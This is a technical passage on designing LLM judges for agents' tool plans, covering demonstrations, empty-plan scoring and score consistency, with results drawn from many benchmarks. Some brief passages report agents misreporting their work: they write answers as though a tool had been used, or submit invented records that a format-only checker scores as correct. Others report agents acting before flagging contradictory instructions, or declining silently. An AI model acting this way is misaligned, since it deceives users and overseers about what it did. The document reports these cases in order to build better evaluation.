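Adding examples beyond the first few seems to help little. When Chen and colleagues doubled the number of examples from four to eight, the overall correlation stayed the same for GPT-5.5 and rose by 0.065 for Qwen3-32B. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, judges made more errors with a long prompt containing 14 examples than with a short one containing four, though the long prompt also had stricter rules. Examples helped GPT-5 much more with Zhang and colleagues' clock drawings, but that prompt contained 30 examples, and five or six might have worked nearly as well.

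Some judges do worse with demonstrations. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a test of whether an LLM can stand in for a human annotator. The test takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks whether the three still agree roughly as well as before. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. They ran it on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with tasks from rating summaries to spotting irony.

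Across 201 combinations of judge and dataset, judges passed 37.3% of the time without examples and 35.3% with them. The overall figures hide large differences between models:

| Judge | Datasets passed without examples | Datasets passed with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41% | 29% |
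| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29% | 24% |

Omar and colleagues compare prompts this way for 13 judges. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro passed more datasets with examples, while five judges passed fewer and seven passed the same number. They tested each judge on at most 20 datasets, so a change of one or two could be luck, but adding examples clearly has no general benefit.

The effect of examples also depends on what the judge is rating. Examples made all three Gemini models agree more with people about the safety of chatbot conversations, but less on a set of preferences between chatbot answers. Omar and colleagues also varied the number of examples and found that more could help, but the trends were mixed and depended on the dataset.

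Four to six demonstrations seem a reasonable starting point for tool plans. That's enough to cover the four combinations of high and low scores, a plan just below the pass mark and a correct plan with no calls. More are worth adding only if they bring the judge's scores measurably closer to human scores on labelled plans. A developer who changes the model should run this comparison again.

### When the examples are good and the judge still fails

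The most discouraging result comes from *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gave judges almost ideal examples. The paper collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 maths exam problems. Experts had marked each answer step by step. The judges received the problem, the student's answer and a model solution showing how many marks each step earns. For comparison, the judges also marked 224 solutions that LLMs pretending to be students wrote for the same problems.

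In one test, the prompt also contained two graded answers to the same problem, one with a high score and one with a low score. Real students wrote both, and neither was among the answers the judge had to grade.

| Judge and solutions | Exact marks, no examples | Exact marks, two examples | Off by 2 or more, no examples | Off by 2 or more, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, students | 37.9% | 39.3% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
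| Gemini 3 Pro, students | 37.7% | 38.3% | 28.7% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, LLMs | 57.8% | 58.5% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, LLMs | 67.6% | 58.5% | 12.8% | 17.9% |

The examples made hardly any difference on the students' work. Humans can mark these answers fairly consistently. In a sample of 50, a second marker gave the same mark as the first on 82% of answers and never differed by 2 or more.

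The judges often spotted the students' mistakes but misjudged how many points to deduct. In one case, a student checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the general result, then made an error in the final sum. Gemini identified both problems but gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5. Demonstrations ought to fix this kind of scoring error.

One explanation is that a high example and a low one show what very good and very bad answers are worth, but not how many marks the judge should take off an answer with two serious gaps. This is an argument for including a middling tool plan near the pass mark, with its working, rather than relying on the extremes.

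The LLM-written solutions are closer to tool plans, since LLM agents write those too. Qwen improved slightly on them, but Gemini's exact matches fell by 9 points. Mao and colleagues don't explain the fall. Perhaps the examples of students' work misled Gemini about what to expect from an LLM's. If so, a developer should use real plans from the agent being judged as examples, not plans that people made up.

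### Choosing the demonstrations

The results above give developers some reason to choose labelled plans from across the scale as examples for the prompt. In the Microsoft study, the examples covered every score, and the judges' scores became more varied. In Chen and colleagues' study, the examples matched each question's exam level but did not necessarily cover the full range of values. There, 98% to 100% of the models' predictions fell between 0.2 and 0.6, though about 13% of the true values were 0.2 or lower. The tasks are so different that this comparison is only suggestive.

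The Microsoft researchers also preferred the shortest examples, to save space. That's risky with tool plans because short plans usually have few calls. If every demonstration has only one or two calls, the judge sees no examples of counting more, and if the short plans all score high, it may start to favor short plans. It's better to vary length and quality independently, for instance by including a long plan that deserves a 10.

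Giving the judge the same demonstrations for every plan is the safer default when all plans are held to the same pass mark, because changing the examples may change the judge's standard from one plan to the next. Mao and colleagues picked examples to match each problem, but most new requests won't already have a scored plan to use as a match. Lail and Markham drew a random example for each question. A shift in the judge's standard between questions didn't matter for them because they compared only answers to the same question.

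*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) found that GPT-3 tended to repeat the labels that appeared most often among its examples and those nearest the end of the prompt. Changing the examples or their order could move its accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time. Current models are far better and probably less sensitive, but this is easy to check. A developer can have the judge score 50 labelled plans twice with the demonstrations in one order, then once with them in a different order. If the scores change more after the reordering than between the first two runs, order matters for that judge. Whatever the result, it's sensible to mix high- and low-scoring plans, avoid ending with a run of similar scores, and keep the order fixed afterwards.

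**Leakage into the test set.** A plan that appears in the prompt with its scores can't also be used to test the judge, because the judge only has to copy the answer. Other plans for the same request can't be used either, because the demonstration lists what the request needs. Rewording the request doesn't fix this. In *AgentJudgeBench*, for example, a demonstration based on the easy version of a request would give away the correct plan for the hard version.

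Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by taking examples from different reading passages, not just different questions. A developer can do the same for tool plans by splitting the labelled data by request, keeping all versions of a request and all plans for it on the same side. A developer who tries several sets of demonstrations and keeps the best should also set aside some plans for a final test. Otherwise the winning set may just have happened to suit the plans used to choose it, and its measured accuracy will be too high.

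Judges can also copy scores from the prompt without picking up the reasons for them, as some of Li, Dou and colleagues' judges did with labelled reference answers. If every demonstration has a score of 3 or 10, a judge might similarly give too many 3s and 10s. Including one or two plans with middling scores should help, as should having the judge count needs and tool calls before it gives a score.

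A developer can test whether the judge is copying scores by replacing one demonstration with another that has a different but equally correct score. For example, a plan that meets one need out of three and gets a 3 for coverage could be replaced with one that meets two and gets a 7. The scores of the plans being judged should stay the same. If they rise, the judge is responding to the demonstration's score rather than its working, and anyone who corrects the judge's scores afterwards will need to refit the correction every time the demonstrations change.

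## The correct-empty plan

Sometimes the best plan has no tool calls. If a user asks only what currency people use in Rome, the agent should just answer. Both formulas are undefined in this case, because coverage is 0/0 when the request needs no tools and relevance is 0/0 when the plan has no calls.

The score bands are ambiguous for a correct empty plan. The earlier coverage bands give a plan 0 if it meets none of the needs and 10 if it meets all of them. When there are no needs, both descriptions are true. The relevance bands have the same flaw when there are no calls, so a judge could give a correct empty plan either 0 or 10 and justify the score from the rubric.

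The rubric therefore needs an explicit convention. This one covers all four cases:

| | Plan has calls | Plan is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Request needs tools** | Use the usual formulas | Coverage 0, relevance 10 |
| **Request needs no tools** | Coverage 10, relevance 0 | Coverage 10, relevance 10 |

The formulas produce the zeros. The tens are conventions that all follow from one rule: a plan loses coverage only for needs it fails to meet, and relevance only for calls it didn't need to make.

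### Should a wrongly empty plan get 10 for relevance?

People are likely to dispute the top-right cell. A 10 looks absurd for a plan that does nothing for a user who needed something done. Scoring such plans 10 also gives a planner that never calls a tool a perfect average for relevance.

Giving empty plans a 10 for relevance makes the scores more informative. If a plan has calls and its coverage is 0, none of those calls is useful, so its relevance is also 0. Coverage 0 with relevance 10 can therefore only mean a wrongly empty plan. If wrongly empty plans scored 0 on both ratings, they would look the same as plans that call the wrong tools, which is a different fault with a different fix. For plans of up to 20 calls, coverage 10 with relevance 0 can only mean that the agent called tools for a request that needed none.

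With a 10 for relevance, a wrongly empty plan still averages 5 across the two ratings, so separate pass marks are especially important here. Average relevance should also exclude empty plans, which should be counted separately.

A program can detect an empty plan and fill in the 10 for relevance, so the judge only has to decide whether the request needs any tools. Coverage for an empty plan must be either 0 or 10, so a 5 is always a mistake.

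### Empty plans in AgentJudgeBench

The scoring program that Verma and colleagues built has its own conventions. Here is how it scores an empty plan for the request about a flight to Rome and the weather there, compared with the plan that only searches for hotels:

| Metric | Empty plan | Hotels only |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 0 | 0 |
| Parameter structure | 1 | 0 |
| Sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 |
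| Average | 0.25 | 0 |

The empty plan gets full marks for parameter structure because it contains no calls with wrong arguments. The same reasoning gives it a 10 for relevance, and that reasoning is fine for a single metric. But Verma and colleagues average the four metrics to report each plan-writing model's accuracy, so an empty plan earns a quarter of the marks.

It would also make a judge look less accurate for sensibly giving the empty plan 0 on all four metrics, because the judge's alignment with the program would be only 75%.

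The researchers removed empty outputs before judging, so the convention had no effect on the judges' results and the benchmark provides no evidence about how judges score empty plans.

Crediting an empty output for having no faults can distort scores much more in other rubrics. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a program that scores agents on collecting trade records. An empty data file scored 0.648 out of 1 if it came with tidy metadata and a well-kept log. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones, because the program checked the format and the agent's own report but didn't check the data.

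### Why a plan might be empty

An empty plan can be a good decision, a bad decision or a malfunction:

| Reason | Example | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs no tool | "What currency do I need in Rome?" | 10 |
| No available tool fits | "Book me a table in Rome", with no restaurant tool | 10 |
| The agent has to ask something first | "Find me a flight to Rome", with no date | 10 |
| The planner declined | "Cancel all my bookings", with no confirmation | 10 if the developer's rules justify declining, otherwise 0 |
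| The planner failed | A flight request followed by unreadable output | 0 |

The second row requires a change to the list of needs. If the only need on the list is a restaurant booking that no tool can make, the empty plan meets no needs and gets 0. The list should therefore contain only needs that at least one available tool could help meet. Then, if the user wants a flight and a restaurant table but no tool can help book the table, a plan that searches for the flight gets full coverage.

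In the third row, the plan deserves a 10 only if the agent has no other way to find the missing detail. If it can look up the trip in the user's calendar, the plan should start with that lookup.

For the last row, it's best to have a program record the output as a failure before any judging. Some software turns output it can't read into an empty list, which makes a malfunction look like a decision to call no tools. This could happen often with a weak model. Verma and colleagues lost 15.6% of the outputs from SmolLM3-3B, mainly because they couldn't read them as lists of tool calls.

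The judge can't tell which of these reasons applies from the plan alone. *When2Call* (2025), a test of whether models know when to use tools, has four responses: calling a tool, answering directly, asking a follow-up question, and admitting that the request is impossible. The last three produce the same empty plan. Every question in the test requires information from a tool, so a direct answer is always made up, but a follow-up question or an admission that the request is impossible may be right.

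A developer could have the agent return a short reason with each empty plan. The judge should still decide independently whether the request needs tools, because an agent that wrongly skips a tool may give a convincing reason. The reason is more useful for diagnosing the fault afterwards than for scoring the plan.

### When does a request need a tool?

For many questions, the answer depends on how much the agent already knows. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs. Each model answered once without web search, once with compulsory search and once with a free choice. An LLM judge scored the answers for factual accuracy. These are the results for four of the models:

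| Model | Score without search | Score with compulsory search | How often it chose to search | Best rate in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 30% | 61% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 100% | 57% |

An empty plan would often be right for GPT-5.5 and wrong for Llama 3.2 on the same question. A judge that sees only the request, the tools and the plan lacks the information to distinguish these cases. Even the best search rate can be determined only in hindsight, by comparing the answers with and without search.

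The study also supports penalizing needless calls. GPT-OSS-120B scored high on 150 of the questions without searching, and searching made 48 of those answers worse. Searching improved 154 of the other 350 answers.

A rubric can set a common standard for when a tool call is necessary, so the judge doesn't have to work out what a particular agent knows. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), GPT-5 Nano judges whether individual calls are necessary while another model is in training. Its prompt defines a call as necessary if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore whether the tool's input looks reasonable, which is sensible because a well-written call can still be unnecessary.

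"Competent" is still vague. A clearer rule for tool plans would be that a request needs a tool if it depends on current information, private data, a calculation too hard to do reliably without one, or an action such as making a booking. Requests that depend only on stable common knowledge don't need one. This rule will sometimes be too generous to a weak model that doesn't know a common fact, but judges can apply it consistently.

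### Agents skip needed tools more often than they call needless ones

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, gave models 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that don't, with tools available in both cases. The tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Skipped a needed tool | Called a tool when none was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 0.8% |
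| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 98.4% |

Of the 19 models in the main comparison, 17 made needless calls on at most 1.6% of the tasks that didn't need a tool. The exceptions were the two Llama models. Size doesn't explain this, since Qwen2.5-72B made no needless calls.

All 19 models skipped needed tools much more often than that, so many of the runs without a tool call were mistakes. From Soni's figures, the share works out to about 26% for Grok 4.3 and 46% for Qwen2.5-7B. A judge that gave every empty plan a 10 would be wrong that often on this mix of tasks.

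Soni labelled the runs by majority vote between a rule-based program and two LLM judges. The three raters agreed on needless calls 95% of the time, but kappa was only 0.23, probably because most models almost never made such calls. This is another reason to test a judge on a set with plenty of both kinds of empty plan.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested more broadly whether agents know when to hold back. In each of their 263 pairs of tasks, the agent should act on one task and hold back on the other. The two tasks differ in only one detail of the request, the tools or the environment. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

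The benchmark has eight reasons to hold back. An agent can recognise five of them before it calls anything:

- a required detail is missing
- the requested action is ambiguous
- the instructions contradict each other
- the stakes are too high to proceed without checking
- the tools can't do the job

The other three are tool failures, conflicting evidence and risks that emerge during the task. The agent discovers these only by using tools, so an empty plan would be wrong. A judge that scores plans before they run should give credit for holding back only when one of the first five reasons applies. Even then, the right plan may include a harmless look-up, because the benchmark requires the agent to withhold only the critical action.

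Models did best when the tools couldn't do the job, averaging 67%, and got only 33% when the instructions contradicted each other. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. A judge that read the plan before it was carried out might have prevented that.

In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have refrained from acting, they did so without telling the user, and these runs earned no credit. A judge of tool plans may have to be more lenient, because the explanation to the user usually isn't part of the plan.

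### How existing evaluators treat empty plans

According to its documentation, Arize's *Tool Selection* evaluator is an LLM judge that labels each choice of tools correct or incorrect. The judge labels a choice incorrect if the agent calls a tool when none was needed or calls none when one was required. Both mistakes score 0, so a developer has to read the explanation to find out which occurred.

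A similar evaluator from Splunk takes the majority of several yes-or-no verdicts from an LLM. By its criteria, an empty plan is correct if the user has no unanswered request, if no tool can help, or if the conversation already contains the necessary information. For example, if the agent found the Rome forecast two messages ago, it doesn't need to check again, but a judge given only the latest message would score the empty plan 0. The judge's prompt should therefore include the earlier conversation.

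Neither evaluator's documentation gives an accuracy figure for the judge.

*UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, makes the judge's job much easier on tasks where no tool fits by including the correct answer, an empty list of calls, in the judge's prompt. The judge gives the agent 1 for declining politely or answering directly and 0 for making up a use for a tool. This works for a fixed test set, but it doesn't show whether a judge can recognise a correct-empty plan by itself.

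Some evidence comes from text answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as a request for a dog's dose of medicine that leaves out the dog's weight. It uses one LLM judge to decide whether a model declined to give a definite answer and another to check whether definite answers were correct. A correctness check alone could mark a justified refusal as a failure, because an empty or cautious response contains no answer to match against a reference.

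The first judge, Llama 3.1 8B, matched human labels on 88% of a sample. But it only had to recognise that a model was declining, which is trivial when the plan is empty. Deciding whether the model should have declined is harder, and the benchmark uses its own labels for that.

No published study seems to have tested how accurately LLM judges score empty tool plans. The closest is probably *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which LLM judges assessed tool calls without seeing the correct ones. Open Qwen3 judges with at least 8 billion parameters agreed with commercial judges more than 80% of the time. However, judges can agree and still be wrong, and one of the study's two datasets includes only requests that need a tool call.

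### A pair of demonstrations

Without direct evidence, the safest approach is to show the judge both kinds of empty plan. Here is a made-up pair:

```
DEMONSTRATION A: CORRECTLY EMPTY

Request:   What currency do I need in Rome?
Tools:     search_flights, get_weather, search_hotels,
           convert_currency

Needs:     None. The answer is stable common knowledge.
Plan:      No calls.

Coverage:  10  (no unmet needs)
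Relevance: 10  (no unnecessary calls)

DEMONSTRATION B: WRONGLY EMPTY

Request:   How much are 500 kroner worth today in the
           currency I need in Rome?
Tools:     search_flights, get_weather, search_hotels,
           convert_currency

Needs:     Today's value of 500 kroner in euros: not met.
           convert_currency could provide it.
Plan:      No calls.

Coverage:  0   (0 of 1 needs)
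Relevance: 10  (no unnecessary calls)
```

The two requests are on the same subject and have the same tools and the same empty plan. The only important difference is that the second request depends on today's exchange rate. A judge can't score both correctly by looking only at the empty plan or the word "currency".

The list of needs comes before the plan so that the judge determines what the request requires before it evaluates what the agent did. The first demonstration includes `convert_currency` as a deliberate distraction because it's related to the request but wouldn't help answer it.

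A second pair could keep the request the same and change the tools. If the user asks whether it will rain in Rome on 3 May, an empty plan is correct when the agent has no way to look up the forecast, and wrong when it has `get_weather`. This would teach the judge to check the list of tools, which the currency pair doesn't require.

The extra demonstration needn't make the prompt much longer. Demonstration B has low coverage and high relevance, so it could replace the earlier example that has only an outbound flight. But the prompt would then no longer include an incomplete plan with some useful calls, unless the example near the pass mark is one.

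### Testing whether the judge has become too lenient

If the prompt contains only Demonstration A, the judge might learn that empty plans get a 10 rather than to check whether the request needs tools. It might also give short plans higher scores in general. A prompt with only Demonstration B carries the opposite risk, that the judge will mark down every empty plan. If a developer used those scores to train or select agents, they would favour agents that always call a tool, like the Llama 3.1 models in Soni's test.

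To check for this, a developer can collect 50 correctly empty plans and 50 wrongly empty ones, then have the judge score all of them with different prompts. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Empty-plan demonstrations | Correctly empty plans given a 10 | Wrongly empty plans given a 10 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 75% |
| A only | 96% | 46% | 75% |
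| A and B | 92% | 8% | 92% |

Adding Demonstration A alone makes the judge far more generous to both kinds of plan, but overall accuracy stays at 75%, so the change shows only in the separate rates. These rates are rough because there are only 50 plans of each kind. A true rate of 20% could easily be measured as anywhere between about 10% and 30%.

The test set should also include short, incomplete plans, such as the one that searches for a flight to Rome but doesn't check the weather. That plan's coverage score should stay at 5 whichever demonstrations the prompt contains. If the score rises after the developer adds Demonstration A, the judge has become lenient toward incomplete plans as well as empty ones.

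Another check is to replace the agent with a program that returns an empty plan for every request. If 30 of 100 test requests need no tools, the program's average coverage should be exactly 3. If the judge gives it an average of 4.4 instead, and scored the 30 correctly empty plans properly, it must have given 14 of the other 70 plans a 10, or one in five.

Real planners can behave like this too. Mistral 3.1 never searched in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Soni left two models out of the main comparison because they made no valid calls on tasks that needed them, although a software problem may have contributed in one case. These two models wrote some of their answers as though they had used a tool.

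These planners can pass a check that looks only at a task's outcome. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents partly on whether they leave a database in the right state. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. In one task, a customer asks for a refund on a flight, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. Doing nothing leaves the database in the same state as a proper refusal.

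A judge of tool plans should catch this mistake, because the request needs a look-up and the empty plan has none. The plan's coverage is 0, even though the final state of the database is correct.

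## Consistency across sessions

A judge that handles every kind of plan well today may score the same plans differently next week. Suppose a plan gets a coverage of 6 on Monday and 8 on Thursday, although neither the request nor the plan has changed. There are four possible reasons:

| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between calls | The same prompt sometimes produces a 6 and sometimes an 8 | Send Monday's prompt several times in a row |
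| Material left in the context | Thursday's prompt still contains an old score for the plan | Score the plan in a new conversation |
| An edited prompt | Somebody has reworded a band or replaced a demonstration | Score the plan with both versions of the prompt |
| A changed model | The provider has updated the model | Score the plan with the old version, if it's still available |

Score bands and demonstrations should help most with random variation because they clarify what separates a 6 from an 8. Shared definitions may also bring different models' scores closer together. But bands and demonstrations can't remove an old score from the context, and because they are part of the prompt, editing them may also change scores.

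*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using LLMs to rate language learners, explains that agreement between repeated runs applies only to the prompt and model used in those runs. Scoring the same plans ten times in one afternoon therefore doesn't show whether the judge's scores will stay consistent after the prompt or model changes.

### Random variation between calls

Published figures for an LLM judge's agreement with itself across repeated runs range from very poor to nearly perfect. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), three open-weight models compared 761 pairs of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench and picked the better one or declared a tie. Each model judged every pair three times, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. Agreement across the three runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a small model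 trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of pairs.

At the other extreme, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score sentences completed by other language models, from 0 (harmful) to 10 (fully aligned with human values). Haiku scored 100 of the sentences three times each at temperature 0. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.977, and 94% of the sentences got the same score every time.

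The closest evidence to tool plans comes from Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*. Claude Sonnet 4 scored up to 59 recorded runs of a research agent five times each, with a separate prompt for each of six qualities. The researchers also compared its scores with a person's:

| Quality | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Same score as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Execution efficiency | 0.93 | 35.6% |
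| Tool selection | 0.91 | 86.8% |
| Tool calling | 0.88 | 72.5% |
| Plan adherence | 0.83 | 86.4% |
| Logical consistency | 0.73 | 88.1% |
| Plan quality | 0.63 | 69.5% |

(The scale runs from 0 to 3. The comparison with a person treats 1 and 2 as the same score.)

Scores for tool selection, meaning whether the agent chose the most suitable tool for each subtask, were much steadier than scores for plan quality. A plan-quality score combines several judgments, including whether the plan has the fewest possible steps, uses the best tools and gives the right amount of detail. Coverage and relevance scores are probably closer in steadiness to tool selection, at least when the rubric has the judge check needs and calls one at a time.

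Scores for execution efficiency were the most repeatable but the least accurate. Jia and colleagues suspect that the judge deducted points for faults unrelated to efficiency. If so, it did this in much the same way on every run.

### Why the figures differ so much

Some questions are harder to settle than others. Agreement among the human raters of the MT-Bench pairs had an alpha of only 0.48, so many of those comparisons were probably close. A small random difference in the judge's reasoning can reverse a close verdict.

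The choice of items matters too. Like the constant offset in the five-plan illustration, random noise lowers the ICC less when the plans differ more in quality. If scores don't shift between runs,

$$\mathrm{ICC} \approx \frac{V_{\text{plans}}}{V_{\text{plans}} + V_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $V_{\text{plans}}$ is the variance in quality between plans and $V_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same plan. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the ICC is 0.97 when the plans' quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, but 0.50 when it has one of 0.5.

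Schreiber and Goldstein chose 33 low-scoring, 34 middling and 33 high-scoring sentences, which favours a high ICC. But their judge was steady, with an average standard deviation of only 0.09 points across repeated scores for the same sentence.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a more extreme example with KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes-or-no checklists. A judge's coefficient was only 0.52, but a scorer that made no errors would have got the same figure on those responses.

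When Schreiber and Goldstein raised the temperature from 0 to 0.3, Claude Haiku's scores changed by an average of only 0.21 points. A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical scores either. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score summaries and other outputs ten times with a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed. The scores for a single output still had an average standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 on a 0–1 scale, or about half a point out of 10.

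Consistency also varies widely between models. Haldar and Hockenmaier gave the same three judges an easier task, deciding whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama and 0.79 for Qwen.

A coefficient from somebody else's data is a poor guide to how a judge of tool plans will behave. It's more useful to rescore some real plans and record how often the scores change, by how many points, and how often they cross the pass mark.

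### Whether bands and demonstrations steady the scores

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested demonstrations on the task with news summaries. They added five consistent summaries and five inconsistent ones to the prompt:

| Judge | Alpha, no examples | Alpha, ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.617 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.780 |

Neither the examples nor instructions to reason step by step affected the repeatability of the judges' yes-or-no labels. Examples might help more with 0–10 scores, which have a middle range to define and where much of the uncertainty could be about which number to give.

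More detailed rubrics have a better record. Jia and colleagues used OpenEvolve, a program that has an LLM repeatedly rewrite a prompt, and kept the versions that made the judge's scores vary least between runs. For plan quality, alpha rose from 0.628 to 0.814. The prompts that produced steadier scores often had finer-grained rubrics and explicit scoring criteria, which gave the judge clearer boundaries between scores.

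The largest gain, 38%, was for judging a coding agent's tool calls, where OpenEvolve raised alpha from 0.539 to 0.743. But it started from a prompt that a different program had already rewritten. The original, handwritten prompt had an alpha of 0.829, so OpenEvolve recovered only part of what the first rewrite had lost.

A developer who rewrites a rubric this way should also check each new version against human scores, because a judge that gives every plan a 7 is consistent, but its scores don't separate good plans from bad ones.

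These results fit with Yamauchi and colleagues' finding that a judge's scores were usually about as repeatable without the scoring criteria as with them. Bands seem to reduce random variation when they answer a scoring question that the old prompt left open. They do little if the judge already answers that question the same way each time, even if its answer is wrong.

### What averaging can and can't fix

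A developer can also score each plan several times and take the average. Suppose each score is the reference score plus a shift, which is the same in every call, plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $k$ scores then has a noise variance of $\sigma^2/k$, but the shift doesn't change at all. Here is an illustration with a shift of 0.8 points and noise with a standard deviation of 1:

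| Scores averaged | Standard deviation of the noise | Shift | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.81 |

(The typical error is the root mean square.)

Most of the benefit of repeated calls comes from the first few. After that, nearly all the remaining error comes from the shift between sessions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran 50 trials per question, similarly found diminishing returns from majority voting beyond about 20 trials.

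A judge can also make the same mistake about one particular plan in every call. If it overlooks a missing weather check once, it will probably overlook it again. When the errors in any two calls have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma_{\text{error}}^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\text{error}}^2$ is the variance of the error in a single call. With a correlation of 0.7, averaging five calls reduces the error variance by 24%, compared with 80% for independent errors.

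*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimated these correlations by having judges repeatedly choose the better of two answers. On one set of deliberately tricky pairs, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Extra votes therefore improved accuracy very little. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

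Haldar and Hockenmaier had slightly better results from majority voting on the news summaries:

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

(Accuracy here gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.)

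They conclude that turning off sampling, so that the judge always gives the same answer, makes it less accurate. But it was only 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate than an average single run with sampling. Most of the loss comes from no longer being able to take a vote across several runs. A developer who can afford only one call per plan therefore loses very little accuracy by turning sampling off.

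The gains on RewardBench 2 were larger, though much of that probably came from breaking ties. For tool plans with a fixed pass mark, it makes sense to save the extra calls for plans that score close to it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a plan that scores 2 against a pass mark of 7 is very unlikely to pass if the judge scores it again.

### Old scores in the context

An earlier score can stay in the context when a judge rates several plans in one conversation, or when an agent revises a rejected plan and resubmits it with its history attached. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested how this affects the next score.

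The researchers used 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality, split evenly between summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. One version of the prompt contained no history, and another said the text was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and a previous score, which they picked at random between 0 and 3.99. They attempted 192,000 calls and got 185,271 usable scores.

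The random score contained no information about the text, so it shouldn't have had any effect. This is how much the judges' scores and pass rates changed between the prompt with no history and the one with a previous score:

| Judge | Change in score (0–5) | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
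| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For Claude, the shift is equivalent to 1.4 points on a 0–10 scale. Averaging repeated calls wouldn't remove it, because every call would contain the same earlier score. The effect was much smaller for code reviews (0.05 points on average) than for the other kinds of text (0.28 to 0.34). This is mildly encouraging for tool plans, which also have fairly concrete faults, but five code reviews are a small sample.

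The rubric already had six score bands, so bands alone don't prevent the problem. But those bands had labels like "fair" and "good" instead of features a judge can count. A judge that has to write "1 of 2 needs met" before scoring may be harder to sway. The experiment didn't test this, and Kapetanovic and colleagues list demonstrations among the remedies that still need testing.

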